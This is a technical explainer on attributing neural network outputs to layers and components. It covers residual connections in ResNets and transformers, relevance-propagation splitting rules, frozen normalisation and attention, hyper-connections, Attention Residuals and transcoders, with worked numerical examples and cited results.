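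At a few points, a ResNet halves the height and width of its feature maps and doubles the number of channels. The block's input then differs in shape from its output, so the residual connection needs a projection, usually a 1×1 convolution followed by batch normalisation. The projection is a fixed linear map with an offset, so additivity still holds. But it has a stride of two in each direction, so it uses only one position in four. The earlier blocks' outputs at the other positions can reach the output only through the block's own layers, so they make no direct contribution.

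The usual ResNet ends with an average over all positions and a linear classifier, both of which preserve sums. Its only max-pooling layer comes before the first block, so it affects how credit is assigned to pixels but not how it is divided among blocks. The remaining obstacle is the ReLU after each addition, which does not preserve sums.

### Which residual connections train well

He and colleagues tested whether a residual connection has to be an identity. They trained a 110-layer ResNet with 54 blocks on CIFAR-10, kept the ReLU after each addition, and changed what happened to the signal on the residual connections or in the blocks' own layers (the branch). The errors are medians of five runs:

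| Residual connection | Branch | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | unchanged | 6.61% |
| Gate, almost fully open at the start | unchanged | 6.91% |
| Gate 1 − g | multiplied by g | 8.70% at best |
| 1×1 convolution | unchanged | 12.22% |
| Multiplied by 0.5 | multiplied by 0.5 | 12.35% |
| Gate, half open at the start | unchanged | 12.86% |
| Multiplied by 0.5 | unchanged | above 20% |
| Dropout of one half | unchanged | above 20% |
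| None (plain network) | unchanged | above 20% |

Networks with these modified connections had higher training errors, even though a 1×1 convolution or a gate could learn to imitate the identity, at least approximately. He and colleagues conclude that the modifications make the network harder to train rather than limit what it can represent.

The identity is also the easiest connection for attribution, so accuracy and ease of attribution don't conflict here. If each connection instead multiplied its input by 0.5, the 53 connections after the first block would scale that block's output by 0.5⁵³, or about 10⁻¹⁶.

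### How much the ReLU cuts off

If an entry of the stream is 1 and the block adds −3, the ReLU turns the sum of −2 into 0. An extra term t makes the equation exact again:

x_next = x + f + t, where t = max(0, −(x + f))

Here t is 2. Between two projections, the final stream is exactly the sum of the starting stream, all the block outputs and all the t terms. If the t terms are small, the block outputs make up nearly all of that sum.

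An analyst could also merge t into the block's own credit, which would then be −1, the actual change in the stream. These credits always sum correctly, but they would in a plain network too, where each layer's "change" is the replacement of the previous layer's output with its own. The exact sum is therefore informative about blocks only if the ReLUs cut off little.

Even when the ReLU cuts off no entry in the full network, it can cut one off once a component is removed. For example, if an entry holds 2, one block adds 1, and a later block adds −2.5, the sum is 0.5 and the ReLU leaves it unchanged. Without the first block, the sum is −0.5 and the ReLU returns 0. Removing the first block lowers the entry by 0.5, although the block's direct contribution was 1 and the later block's output stayed fixed.

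Kaiming He and colleagues found that in a 164-layer network, after some training, the weights settle so that the sum is more often above zero and the ReLU does not truncate it. The input to each block has already passed through a ReLU and cannot be negative, so the sum is negative only if the block subtracts more than the input's value. Truncation was more frequent with 1,000 layers. It also matters more in deeper networks. If each ReLU independently truncated 1% of the entries, 58% would pass through 54 blocks untruncated, but only about 3.5% would pass through 333. Real entries are not independent, so these figures are only an illustration.

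For the original ResNet, then, the sum over blocks may be nearly right on many inputs. Anyone can check this for a given input, because the forward pass already computes x and f. He and colleagues give no counts, but other researchers have measured how often ReLUs output zero. A zero at a block's output means x + f was negative or exactly zero, so the share of zeros there shows how often truncation occurs.

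*SparseTrain* (Gong, Ji and colleagues, 2019) gives 40 to 90% as a typical share of zeros after a ReLU. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022) found that in ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, block outputs contained fewer zeros than the layers inside the blocks, and layers near the network's output generally contained more zeros than early layers. *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die* found the same two patterns in ResNets with 20 and 32 layers on CIFAR-10, averaged over ten training runs. A non-negative residual connection should produce the first pattern. *Peeking Behind the Curtains of Residual Learning* derives a lower bound on the chance that an entry stays positive, and for residual layers this bound increases with the mean of the layer's input.

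ResNet-50 has four stages, and the blocks within a stage produce feature maps of the same size. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* reports that the share of non-zero block outputs rises slightly within a stage and drops at the first block of the next. This is probably because each stage after the first begins with a projection, whose output can be negative, so the stream is no longer always zero or above before each addition.

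These counts show that truncation is common enough to matter, especially late in the network, but not how much it removes. Truncating a thousand entries of −0.01 would hardly affect a logit, while truncating a few entries of −5 might. A better measurement would pass the t terms through the classifier's weights and report their total as a share of the logit.

### Channels that keep, mix or overwrite

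Truncation could also help a network erase information. In a pure sum, a block must subtract a value exactly to remove it, but if a ReLU follows the addition, subtracting any larger amount also leaves zero. Longon (2024), in *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, looked for such behaviour in a network trained on ImageNet. For each channel, he generated one image that strongly activated the input arriving by the residual connection and another that strongly activated the block's own output. He then divided the channel's final response to the first image by its response to the second. A high ratio means the channel mostly keeps its input, a ratio near 1 means it mixes the input with the block's output, and a low ratio means the block mostly overwrites the input.

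In blocks with a projection, most channels overwrote their input. Most other blocks had a wider spread of ratios, but in the last block every channel's ratio was in the lowest range. Channels that kept their input had smaller weights in the block, so the block added little to them.

The evidence for erasure is weaker. Many blocks gave a negative output for the image that best activated their input, as erasure would require, but channels that kept their input often did this too. On real images, channels that overwrote their input had more negative correlations between input and block output than the other channels in one block, but not in two others. Longon does not settle on a mechanism.

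The ratios compare responses to artificial images, so they are not shares of any particular prediction. Still, the low ratios in the last block suggest that its own output often outweighs the input from earlier blocks. If so, direct contributions in ResNet-18 would come mostly from the last block, even if the t terms were negligible.

### The pre-activation design

Pre-activation blocks, which keep the normalisation and the ReLU inside the branch, helped most in the deepest networks that He and colleagues trained:

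| Layers, dataset | ReLU after addition | Pre-activation |
|---|---|---|
| 110, CIFAR-10 | 6.61% | 6.37% |
| 164, CIFAR-10 | 5.93% | 5.46% |
| 1,001, CIFAR-10 | 7.61% | 4.92% |
| 1,001, CIFAR-100 | 27.82% | 22.71% |

On ImageNet, the error of a 200-layer network fell from 21.8% to 20.7%, while that of a 152-layer network hardly changed (21.3% and 21.1%).

The cleaner sum does not account for all of the gains. A version that moved only the ReLU and kept the normalisation after each convolution had errors of 6.71% with 110 layers and 5.91% with 164, about the same as the original design. Moving the normalisation as well produced the improvement at these depths. He et al. attribute this improvement to regularisation, because every convolution now receives a normalised input. They also found that the training error of the original design fell very slowly at first in the 1,001-layer network, which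 they attributed to truncation.

Placing a ReLU at the end of the branch, just before the addition, also gives a pure sum. With this design, the 110-layer network had an error of 7.84%. Its blocks can add to the stream but never subtract from it, so the design satisfies the conditions for direct contributions but restricts what the network can compute.

A pre-activation ResNet meets both conditions exactly within one stage, but not across the whole network, because the stream passes through one more normalisation and ReLU between the last addition and the average pooling and classifier. In the deep versions with three-layer blocks, the stream also passes through normalisation and a ReLU before the projections between stages.

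The 1,001-layer network has three stages of 111 blocks. The first block's contribution passes through three ReLUs on the direct route to the classifier, compared with 333 in the original design. An analyst can split the output exactly among the blocks by freezing these three ReLUs at their observed states. Any entry that the last ReLU sets to zero then contributes nothing, no matter which blocks wrote to it.

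### The ResNet version of CLIP

Gandelsman and colleagues write the image vector of CLIP's vision transformers as a sum of contributions from all the layers. Some versions of CLIP instead use a ResNet as the image encoder, with a ReLU after each addition. In *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, Bu and Gandelsman (2025) conclude that the image vector of these versions cannot be written as a sum over layers, and they decompose only the output of the last block and the layer that follows it.

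That layer is attention pooling, which takes the place of average pooling. It treats each position in the final feature map as a token and adds one more token, the average of the others. Several attention heads then gather information into this extra token, and the result is the image vector. With the attention weights held at their observed values, the contribution of channel n through head h is

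(Σᵢ αᵢ zᵢ) v

where αᵢ is the head's attention weight for position i, zᵢ is the channel's value there, and v is a fixed vector taken from the head's weights. Adding these terms over all channels and heads gives the image vector.

Bu and Gandelsman tested these neuron-head pairs in a large ResNet version of CLIP, which classifies ImageNet photographs with 70.7% accuracy. They replaced each pair's contribution with its average over 1,000 images plus a varying amount of one fixed direction, and accuracy stayed at 70.7%. When they summed the contributions over heads and gave each channel a single direction, accuracy fell to 66.9%. Using four directions per channel raised it to 70.0%.

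The perfect match for pairs follows from the formula. The sum in brackets is a single number and v is fixed, so a pair can only add a multiple of v. A channel's total combines one such vector per head, in proportions that vary between images, so a single direction generally can't reproduce it. The experiment therefore confirms the decomposition but provides little information about what training produced.

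The test of sparsity is more informative. Keeping a fixed 20% of the pairs and replacing the rest with their averages reduced accuracy by only about 5 points. Keeping 10% of the pairs gave accuracy nearly 38 points higher than keeping 10% of the channels. Part of this gap is expected because selecting pairs makes it possible to keep only a channel's most useful heads, while selecting channels means keeping or dropping all of a channel's heads together.

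Some pairs were also more specific than their channels. One channel responded most to butterflies, and its pair with one head responded most to butterflies on clothing. Other pairs still responded to several unrelated things. Matching pairs to class names made it possible to mark objects in images without further training. For CLIP's ResNets, this gave a relative improvement of 15% over earlier methods of this type.

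There is no later block to erase these contributions or compensate for their removal, which is an advantage over direct contributions from earlier layers. But the split starts from channel values after the last ReLU, so it does not separate what the last block added from what arrived over its residual connection. The 20% figure also doesn't measure how many components earlier blocks need to produce those values.

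### Following credit through the earlier blocks

Assigning credit to earlier blocks requires a method that follows the signal through the ReLUs. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) uses integrated gradients for this in ResNet-50. It computes contributions to the top logit with ten steps between baseline and input, then sums them over the positions in each channel. It does this for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, which gives one number per channel and image in each chosen block. For each image, the numbers in a layer sum to the difference between the top logit and its baseline value, apart from the error of using only ten steps. The method doesn't need a clean stream, but its results depend on the baseline.

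Relevance propagation needs an extra rule for ResNets, because relevance that arrives at an addition has to divide between the residual connection and the branch. Take again the inputs of 3 and −1 whose sum has a relevance of 4, with the 3 now arriving over the residual connection and the −1 from the branch:

| Rule | Residual connection | Branch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to signed values | 6 | −2 | 4 |
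| In proportion to absolute values | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Half each | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Everything to the branch | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Full relevance to both | 4 | 4 | 8 |

In *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, Otsuki, Iida and colleagues compared splitting by absolute values with splitting in half. They also tried sending all the credit to the branch wherever the residual connection is an identity, reasoning that an identity transforms nothing. They used a ResNet-50 and 1,000 ImageNet images. The insertion score measures how quickly the class's probability rises as pixels are added in order of credit, and the deletion score measures how slowly it falls as they are removed. The overall score is the insertion score minus the deletion score, and higher is better.

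Splitting relevance by absolute values at every addition scored 0.545, and splitting it in half scored 0.517. Both rules scored 0.510 when identity connections received no relevance. Grad-CAM, the best method outside relevance propagation, scored 0.371, and ordinary relevance propagation scored 0.011. On a dataset of bird photographs, the absolute-value rule scored 0.582 and the best alternative scored 0.457.

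Much of this lead probably comes from another step, in which Otsuki and colleagues round the finished map to eight levels because the raw map concentrates too much on irrelevant regions. Without the rounding, the variant that scored 0.510 scored 0.376, about the same as Grad-CAM. The rounding therefore raised the score by 0.134, while the choice of splitting rule changed it by at most 0.035. A rule that gives the identity connections no credit did almost as well as the others, so this test does not reliably show whether a split describes the addition correctly.

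Otsuki and colleagues also checked 100 images and found that relevance summed to the predicted probability at three depths. Any rule that divides relevance without losing any passes this check. Sarpong and Commey point out that some of these rules can assign relevance to an input feature that has no effect on the output.

### Why the split is a convention

Addition is linear, so it might seem to have only one correct split. If the arriving relevance is the sum's value times its slope, the signed rule gives each path its own value times that slope. This is gradient times activation, the only rule in the table under which a path's credit doesn't depend on the other path's value. Here the slope is 2, so the credits are 6 and −2.

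Researchers avoid the signed rule because the division can go wrong when the two paths nearly cancel. If the paths contribute 3 and −2.99, their sum is 0.01 and, with a slope of 2, its relevance is 0.02. The signed rule multiplies this relevance by 3/0.01 = 300 and by −2.99/0.01 = −299, which correctly gives credits of 6 and −5.98. But a common safeguard is to add a small constant to the denominator, and a constant of 0.01 would halve both credits. If a different rule in a later layer had sent back a relevance of 1 instead of 0.02, the credits would be 300 and −299. *REACH* (2026), a paper on networks for vehicle radio, raises this problem for residual additions and uses gradient times input instead, which needs no division.

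Without the signed rule, conservation alone doesn't determine how to split relevance between the two paths at each addition. *Playing the network backward* (2026) shows this within a framework that treats attribution as a game. Any fixed split, such as 70% and 30%, leaves every value in the forward pass unchanged, and the paper calls its own even split a convention. Its software instead sends the full relevance along both paths. Every route back to the input crosses each addition once, so with 16 blocks all the relevance at the input is 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times what the even split would give, but the normalised map is the same.

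Papers therefore handle residual connections differently. *A Novel Multimodal RUL Framework for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2025) divides relevance equally and calls this LRP-0, a name that others use for the signed rule. Nyiri and Gibaru propagate relevance separately through the connection and the branch, then rescale each so that its total is the same at both ends of the block. Without the rescaling, they saw artefacts in the maps, which they trace mainly to the projections that skip positions.

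Gibaru and Nyiri write each rule in the same form, as the flow of relevance that conserves the total and is closest to a reference flow. The rules differ only in the reference. For the basic rule, the reference is the signed contributions from the forward pass. Other rules treat positive and negative contributions separately or ignore the negative ones, as Otsuki and colleagues do inside the branch. In ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network whose internal values can be negative, the rule that keeps only positive contributions loses part of the output, and the basic rule no longer equals gradient times input. A rule that gives more weight to positive contributions in more active units conserved the output and scored highest on Gibaru and Nyiri's faithfulness test.

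## Whether the assumptions hold in transformers

Most current transformers have the layout of a pre-activation ResNet, without the projections that interrupt it. Each attention layer or feedforward block takes in a normalised copy of the stream and adds its output to the stream itself:

x_next = x + f(Norm(x))

The pre-norm layout keeps normalisation inside each residual branch, so the residual stream is an exact sum up to the last addition. The final normalisation is the only nonlinear step between that sum and the logits.

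### Normalising after the addition

The original transformer of 2017 and BERT, an early text encoder that researchers still study widely, normalise the stream itself:

x_next = Norm(x + f(x))

In this post-norm layout, suppose x is (3, 0) and the block adds (0, 4). The root mean square of the sum, (3, 4), is √((9 + 16)/2) = 3.54, and dividing by it gives (0.85, 1.13). The first coordinate falls from 3 to 0.85 even though the block added nothing to it, so the final stream is not the sum of the block outputs.

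Freezing every normalisation scale at its observed value restores a sum, but each block's output is then divided by the scale at its own addition and at every later one. BERT-base has 12 layers with two additions each, so the output of the first attention layer passes through 24 normalisations on the direct route, compared with one in a pre-norm model. If each block's output is about as large as the stream and unrelated to it in direction, each normalisation divides by about √2, and 24 of them divide by about 4,000. Learned scale parameters can offset some of this shrinkage, but without that offset early blocks get almost no direct credit, much as in a plain network.

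Pre-norm has its own drawback, which *Attention Residuals* (Kimi Team, Moonshot AI, 2026) describes. The residual stream grows as blocks add to it, so later blocks have to produce larger outputs to have any influence. This probably gives late blocks a larger share of the direct contributions.

### The frozen scale

Suppose the final residual stream of a pre-norm model is (3, 4), with a root mean square of 3.54, and the logit is the first coordinate after normalisation, 0.85. Removing the component that wrote (0, 4) changes the stream to (3, 0), which lowers the root mean square to 2.12 and raises the logit to 1.41. With the scale frozen at 3.54, the component's direct contribution to the logit is 0, so the predicted change is also 0.

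The size of the error follows from a little algebra. Let r be the final stream, c the component's output, s the scale with the component present and s′ the scale without it. Removing the component lowers the logit by

w·c / s + w·(r − c) × (1/s − 1/s′)

The first term is the direct contribution. The second is the effect of rescaling everything else, here 3 × (0.283 − 0.471) = −0.57. Removing the component that wrote (3, 0) lowers the logit by 0.85, which equals its direct contribution. So the direct contributions sum to the logit, 0.85, but the effects of removal sum to 0.28.

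*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) says that with a frozen scale, the contributions only approximately reconstruct the logit. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) reports contributions whose sum exceeds a 4.31-logit margin by 0.04. Freezing can't be the cause, because dividing every term by the observed scale gives the observed logit exactly. Rounding or an omitted constant is more likely. Freezing is an approximation only when the contributions are used to predict what happens if a component changes.

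The second term in the formula is proportional to the logit that remains. This is a good reason to explain the difference between two logits, because the difference is often much smaller than either logit. For two nearly tied tokens, rescaling barely changes the difference.

### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed the normalisation instead of approximating it. The only non-linear step in LayerNorm is the division by the standard deviation, so they replaced each vector's own standard deviation with a constant, the average over a batch of text. Making this change everywhere at once ruins the model, so they changed one normalisation at a time, starting with those in front of the feedforward blocks, and fine-tuned the model briefly after each change. An extra training penalty kept vectors at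 different positions similar in size, which made the process more stable.

The procedure worked on all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The table gives the loss on held-out web text (lower is better). The control models had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept LayerNorm.

| Model | Fine-tuning steps | Control | Without LayerNorm | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
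| Small | 300 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| Medium | 500 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| Large | 600 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| XL | 800 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap. The XL model also failed badly on a few unusual sequences. On the Pile, a broader collection of text, its mean loss was 130, but its median was 1.09, close to the original model's 1.01. After Baroni and colleagues removed sequences containing tokens that never occur in the fine-tuning data, the mean fell to 2.40, compared with 2.37 for the original.

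They then compared direct logit attribution with the effect it estimates. For each attention head in GPT-2 Small, they subtracted the head's output from the final stream, recomputed the last normalisation and recorded the change in the correct token's logit. This left the later blocks' outputs unchanged, so the frozen normalisation scale was the only source of error. The average discrepancy was 49% of the average effect in the original model and 58% in the control.

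The error was zero in the model without LayerNorm, as it has to be when everything after the last addition is linear. The main finding is the 49%, which is larger than Rushing and Nanda's estimate of about 30%. But the test used single logits, and the error is probably smaller for logit differences.

Some components affect the output mainly through the LayerNorm scale. Researchers had earlier found "confidence neurons" in the last feedforward block of GPT-2. These units have large output weights but push all logits about equally, so their direct contributions barely affect the probabilities. Like the component that wrote (0, 4), they can make the model less confident by enlarging the stream, which shrinks the differences between logits. Baroni and colleagues replaced the values of three such units in GPT-2 Medium with their averages. The loss rose in the original model but did not change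 in the model without LayerNorm. That model was also overconfident. The average entropy of its predictions, which measures how widely they spread over tokens, was 2.53 instead of 2.86.

Removing LayerNorm did not make attribution patching more accurate. Nanda had identified normalisation as a particular problem for gradient estimates of large patches, so Baroni and colleagues tested patches to the whole residual stream on 480 prompts from the name task. Averaged over layers, the error was 0.026 worse without LayerNorm than in the control, with a standard deviation of 0.082. They conclude that other non-linearities probably limit the method. The result makes normalisation an unlikely main cause of the error, but it doesn't rule out some effect in the original GPT-2, because fine-tuning also altered the rest of the network.

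### Frozen attention weights

An attention head multiplies its attention weights by value vectors, which it moves between positions. Both the weights and the value vectors depend on the input. Freezing the weights, as Golden's detached Jacobian does, makes the head linear in the value vectors, but the attribution then omits the input's effect on where the head attends.

Suppose an attention head attends to two positions whose values are 5 and 1, and an earlier component has raised the first position's score from 0 to 2 while the second stays at 0. The attention weights are then 0.88 and 0.12, and the output is 4.52. Without the earlier component, both weights would be 0.5 and the output would be 3, so the component raises the output by 1.52. An attribution that holds the attention weights fixed leaves out this effect and credits the component only for any part of the values it wrote.

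*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) argues that many components contribute through the queries or keys of attention heads. If such a component also contributes directly to the output, the direct contribution may be a side effect, and the tokens it promotes may have little to do with its function, even if they look plausible. To follow the component's influence, an analyst has to trace paths that end in those queries or keys, as the query-key correction in *AtP* does for single patches.

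### Two relevance rules against leave-one-out

A method that passes credit through the attention weights would therefore seem likely to predict the effects of removal better than one that freezes them. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) that differ on this point. CP-LRP freezes the attention weights and sends all of a head's relevance to the values. AttnLRP sends half to the values and half to the weights, then carries the weights' half back through the softmax with a first-order approximation and divides it equally between queries and keys.

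You et al. fine-tuned BERT-base on two collections of film reviews, SST with short texts and IMDB with longer ones. As a reference, they used each token's leave-one-out score, which is the fall in the predicted class's logit when the model can't attend to that token. They correlated the tokens' relevance with these scores within each text, then averaged the correlations over texts. They also removed tokens cumulatively in order of relevance. The removal score in the table is higher when removing the most relevant tokens first does more damage than removing the least relevant first.

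| Method | SST, correlation | SST, removal score | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, removal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0.78 | 1 | 3.14 |

(Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers and ignores everything else.)

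On SST, freezing the weights more than doubled the correlation. You et al. also switched from AttnLRP's treatment to CP-LRP's in only some layers, and most of the gain came from the middle and later layers. They attribute the problem to the softmax step. For instance, when several scores are large but similar, the slope of the softmax is a poor guide to what happens when one of those tokens is removed. Freezing the weights ignores a real effect, but that can do less harm than estimating the effect badly.

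The evidence for this is narrow. The difference on IMDB is only 0.01, and CP-LRP drops both the softmax step and the equal split between weights and values, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Leave-one-out is also a limited standard. On IMDB its own removal score is less than half that of either relevance rule, which suggests that the effect of removing one token is a poor guide to the effect of removing many. These scores are for input tokens in a post-norm encoder, and the best rule for components may differ, as Jantsch and colleagues found for their own method.

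You et al. found another problem with the equal split. The result depends on the order of multiplication. Let y = x₁x₂x₃, with x₁ = 2, x₂ = 3 and x₃ = 4, so y = 24. If the network computes (x₁x₂)x₃, the third factor gets 12 and the others get 6 each. If it computes x₁(x₂x₃), the first factor gets 12 and the others get 6 each. Both orders compute the same function, and setting any one factor to zero lowers y by 24.

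To check whether this matters in a trained network, they built two versions of a small image classifier that uses attention without a softmax. The versions shared all their weights and differed only in the order of multiplication. AttnLRP's scores for the two versions correlated at 0.79. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both, but this doesn't mean the scores were good, since their correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37.

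### Products and normalisation inside feedforward blocks

Gated feedforward blocks, which most recent language models use, contain a similar product, so the credit that earlier components get for a unit's output again depends on which factor the analyst freezes. The unit's own direct contribution is the same either way.

Slope times input counts the product in a gated unit twice. Halving the gradient corrects this exactly for a ReLU gate without biases, but not for a SiLU gate. Suppose a unit outputs SiLU(g) × u with g = 2 and u = 3. SiLU(2) is 1.76, so the output is 5.28, but half of slope times input is 5.91, about 12% too high. The total is exact only if the analyst also treats the sigmoid inside the SiLU as a constant, which makes the gate linear in g. RelP does both.

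Some models also normalise each branch's output just before adding it to the stream. Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 do this as well as normalising the input:

x_next = x + Norm(f(Norm(x)))

The residual stream is still an exact sum over blocks, since the additional normalization is inside the branch. But splitting a block's output into heads or units now requires freezing another scale. If one head in an attention layer produces (3, 0) and another produces (0, 4), the layer adds (0.85, 1.13) to the stream, before any learned rescaling. Without the second head, it would add (1.41, 0). The first head's contribution grows by two thirds even though its own computation hasn't changed, which could be mistaken for self-repair.

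### When the weights of the sum depend on the input

Hyper-connections and Attention Residuals change the stream itself. In both, the output before the final normalisation still has the form

y = m₀ (w·x₀) + m₁ (w·f₁) + … + m_L (w·f_L)

but the multipliers m, which are all 1 in a plain residual stream, now depend on the input. A block's direct contribution is its multiplier times its readout. With the multipliers frozen at their observed values, the contributions sum exactly to the output.

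A small change in block i's output, with every other block's output held fixed, changes y by

mᵢ × (change in w·fᵢ) + Σⱼ (w·fⱼ) × (change in mⱼ)

In a plain stream the second part is zero, but with input-dependent multipliers it can be large. This is because a block can change the weight of every other block's output without its own output passing through any of them. The direct contribution therefore no longer equals the direct effect of removing the block, even before the final normalisation. The frozen scale causes the same kind of error, but it multiplies all contributions by one shared number, so unlike input-dependent multipliers, it can't change their order.

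### Hyper-connections

In the notation of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), each block updates the parallel streams of a hyper-connected model as follows:

X_next = B X + C f(A X)

Here X holds the streams, A holds the weights the block uses to read from them, and C holds the weights it uses to write to them. The matrix B mixes whole streams with one another and never rearranges the coordinates within them. A block's output therefore reaches the end as the same vector times a single number, its multiplier, however many layers follow.

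Suppose there are two streams and a block writes only to the first, with weight 1. The next mixing matrix keeps 70% of each stream and moves 30% to the other, so the streams now hold 0.7 and 0.3 of the block's output. If the model then combines the streams with weights of 0.9 and 0.4, the multiplier on the block's output is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75.

The original design doesn't constrain the mixing matrices, so their products can grow extremely large. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that the mixing amplified signals up to about 3,000-fold in a 27-billion-parameter model, which also became unstable in training. Their remedy, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), requires every mixing matrix to have non-negative entries, with each row and column summing to 1. The other weights must also be non-negative. The model computes all these weights from the current streams,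 with some learned constants added.

The constraint also helps attribution because each column of the matrix sums to 1, so mixing can't change a block's multiplier if the final step adds the streams. The multiplier is then the sum of the block's output weights and can't reverse the sign of a contribution. In practice the columns don't sum to exactly 1, because the model computes each matrix by alternately rescaling columns and rows and stops after 20 rounds. Over many layers the largest gain reached about 1.6. An analyst should therefore multiply the actual matrices instead of assuming that mixing leaves the multiplier unchanged.

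Several released models use mHC. DeepSeek adopted it for its V4 series. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a modified version with four streams, which rescales the output weights to prevent repeated amplification. Raschka reports in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that GLM-5.3-Flash also has four streams.

Interpretability work on these models has only begun. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a four-stream mHC model with 781 million parameters. They warn that most existing methods assume a single stream and do not transfer directly. They set two streams to zero at one layer, then restored one of them and measured how much of the damage to the predictions was repaired. Averaged over layers, the repaired share ranged from 58% to 84%, depending on the pair. Streams 1 and 3 held similar representations, but restoring stream 3 repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring stream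 1 repaired 67%.

The streams evidently carry overlapping information, so the effect of removing one may understate its contribution. Peng and colleagues also kept the mixing matrices at their original values during these tests, so their results include the responses of later blocks but exclude any change in routing between streams.

### Attention Residuals

With Attention Residuals, the input to layer l is a weighted average instead of a running sum:

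h_l = Σᵢ αᵢ vᵢ

Here vᵢ is an earlier layer's output, or the token's starting vector for i = 0. To compute the weights, the model normalises each vᵢ, takes its dot product with a vector that layer l has learned, and applies a softmax to the results. The final output also uses such an average, so a block's multiplier is its weight in that average.

An average responds to removal very differently from a sum. Suppose the final average has three sources with readouts of 6, 4 and 2 and weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The output is 1.2 + 2 + 0.6 = 3.8, and the middle source has a direct contribution of 2. If it drops out of the average, the other two weights grow to 0.4 and 0.6, and the output is 3.6, a fall of only 0.2. In general, dropping a source with weight α and readout v from an average y lowers the output by

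α / (1 − α) × (v − y)

Dropping a source raises the output if its readout is below the average and lowers it if the readout is above. The last source has a positive direct contribution of 0.6, but dropping it raises the output by 0.77 because its readout of 2 is below the average.

Setting the middle source's output to zero gives another answer. The softmax weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 could come from exponentiated scores of 2, 5 and 3. A zero vector has a score of 0, which exponentiates to 1, so the middle source would still get a sixth of the weight. The output would then be 3.0, a fall of 0.8. In a plain residual stream, zeroing a block's output is the same as leaving the block out of the sum. Here the two interventions give different results, so an analyst has to choose between them, and neither matches the direct contribution of 2.

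Storing every layer's output takes a lot of memory in large models, so the Kimi Team recommend a version that divides the layers into about eight groups. Outputs within a group add up as in an ordinary residual stream, and the softmax gives one weight to each group's total. Their largest test model, with 48 billion parameters, has 54 layers in nine groups. This version is convenient for attribution because all components in a group share one multiplier, so their contributions can be compared as in an ordinary residual stream, and only comparisons between groups depend on the softmax.

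The main released example is Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that Kimi (2026) describes as built on Attention Residuals. Raschka reports that Attention Residuals add about 4% overhead to training and 2% to running the model. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another model that uses the grouped version, with each group spanning four transformer blocks, or eight layers.

In a test with 16 transformer blocks, learned weights that stayed the same for every input achieved more than half of the improvement that Attention Residuals achieved with weights that vary with the input. The loss was 1.766 with the ordinary residual stream, 1.749 with fixed weights, and 1.737 with Attention Residuals. Fixed weights would also make attribution simpler, since each multiplier would be a known constant. But DenseFormer, an earlier design with fixed weights, did no better than the ordinary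 stream in the same comparison (1.767), so the benefit of fixed weights seems to depend on the details of the design.

*Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) examines what the average should be taken over. This choice affects attribution because, if the sources are running sums instead of single outputs, an early block's output is part of every later source, and its multiplier is the sum of those sources' weights.

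The weights may not show how information flows between layers, even though the model computes them explicitly. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) tests this with an ordinary pretrained transformer loaded into software written for Attention Residuals. The software produces a full set of weights for the transformer, although it never learned any such weights.

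## Replacement models in which attribution is linear by construction

After an analyst freezes a transformer's attention weights and normalisation scales, its MLPs are still non-linear. The analyst can freeze them too, but must choose which factor in each gated unit to hold constant. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) also point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that interpretable directions are typically combinations of very many units, each with its own non-linearity, so tracing one direction through an MLP means tracing an unmanageable number of units. An alternative is to train a substitute for the MLP whose parts are easier to interpret, and to trace credit between those parts along paths with no non-linearity.

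### Transcoders

A transcoder is a wide, sparse network that learns to predict an MLP's output from its input. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, who train transcoders on image encoders, write it as

z = φ(W_enc x + b_enc)

output = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is the activation of one feature, which here means a unit of the substitute, not a part of the input such as a pixel. A feature's encoder vector, from W_enc, determines how strongly the feature responds to x. Its decoder vector, from W_dec, is what the feature adds to the output per unit of activation. Training minimises the squared distance between the transcoder's output and the MLP's. Sparsity comes from a penalty on activations or from φ, which in Ding and colleagues' version keeps the 1,024 largest entries and sets the rest to zero.

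Sparse autoencoders reconstruct a vector from itself, so they describe what the vector contains but can't replace the computation that produced it.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) uses a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output at that layer and at each later layer. The reconstruction of one MLP's output is therefore a sum over features from its own layer and all earlier layers. The transcoder's φ is a JumpReLU, which leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise returns zero.

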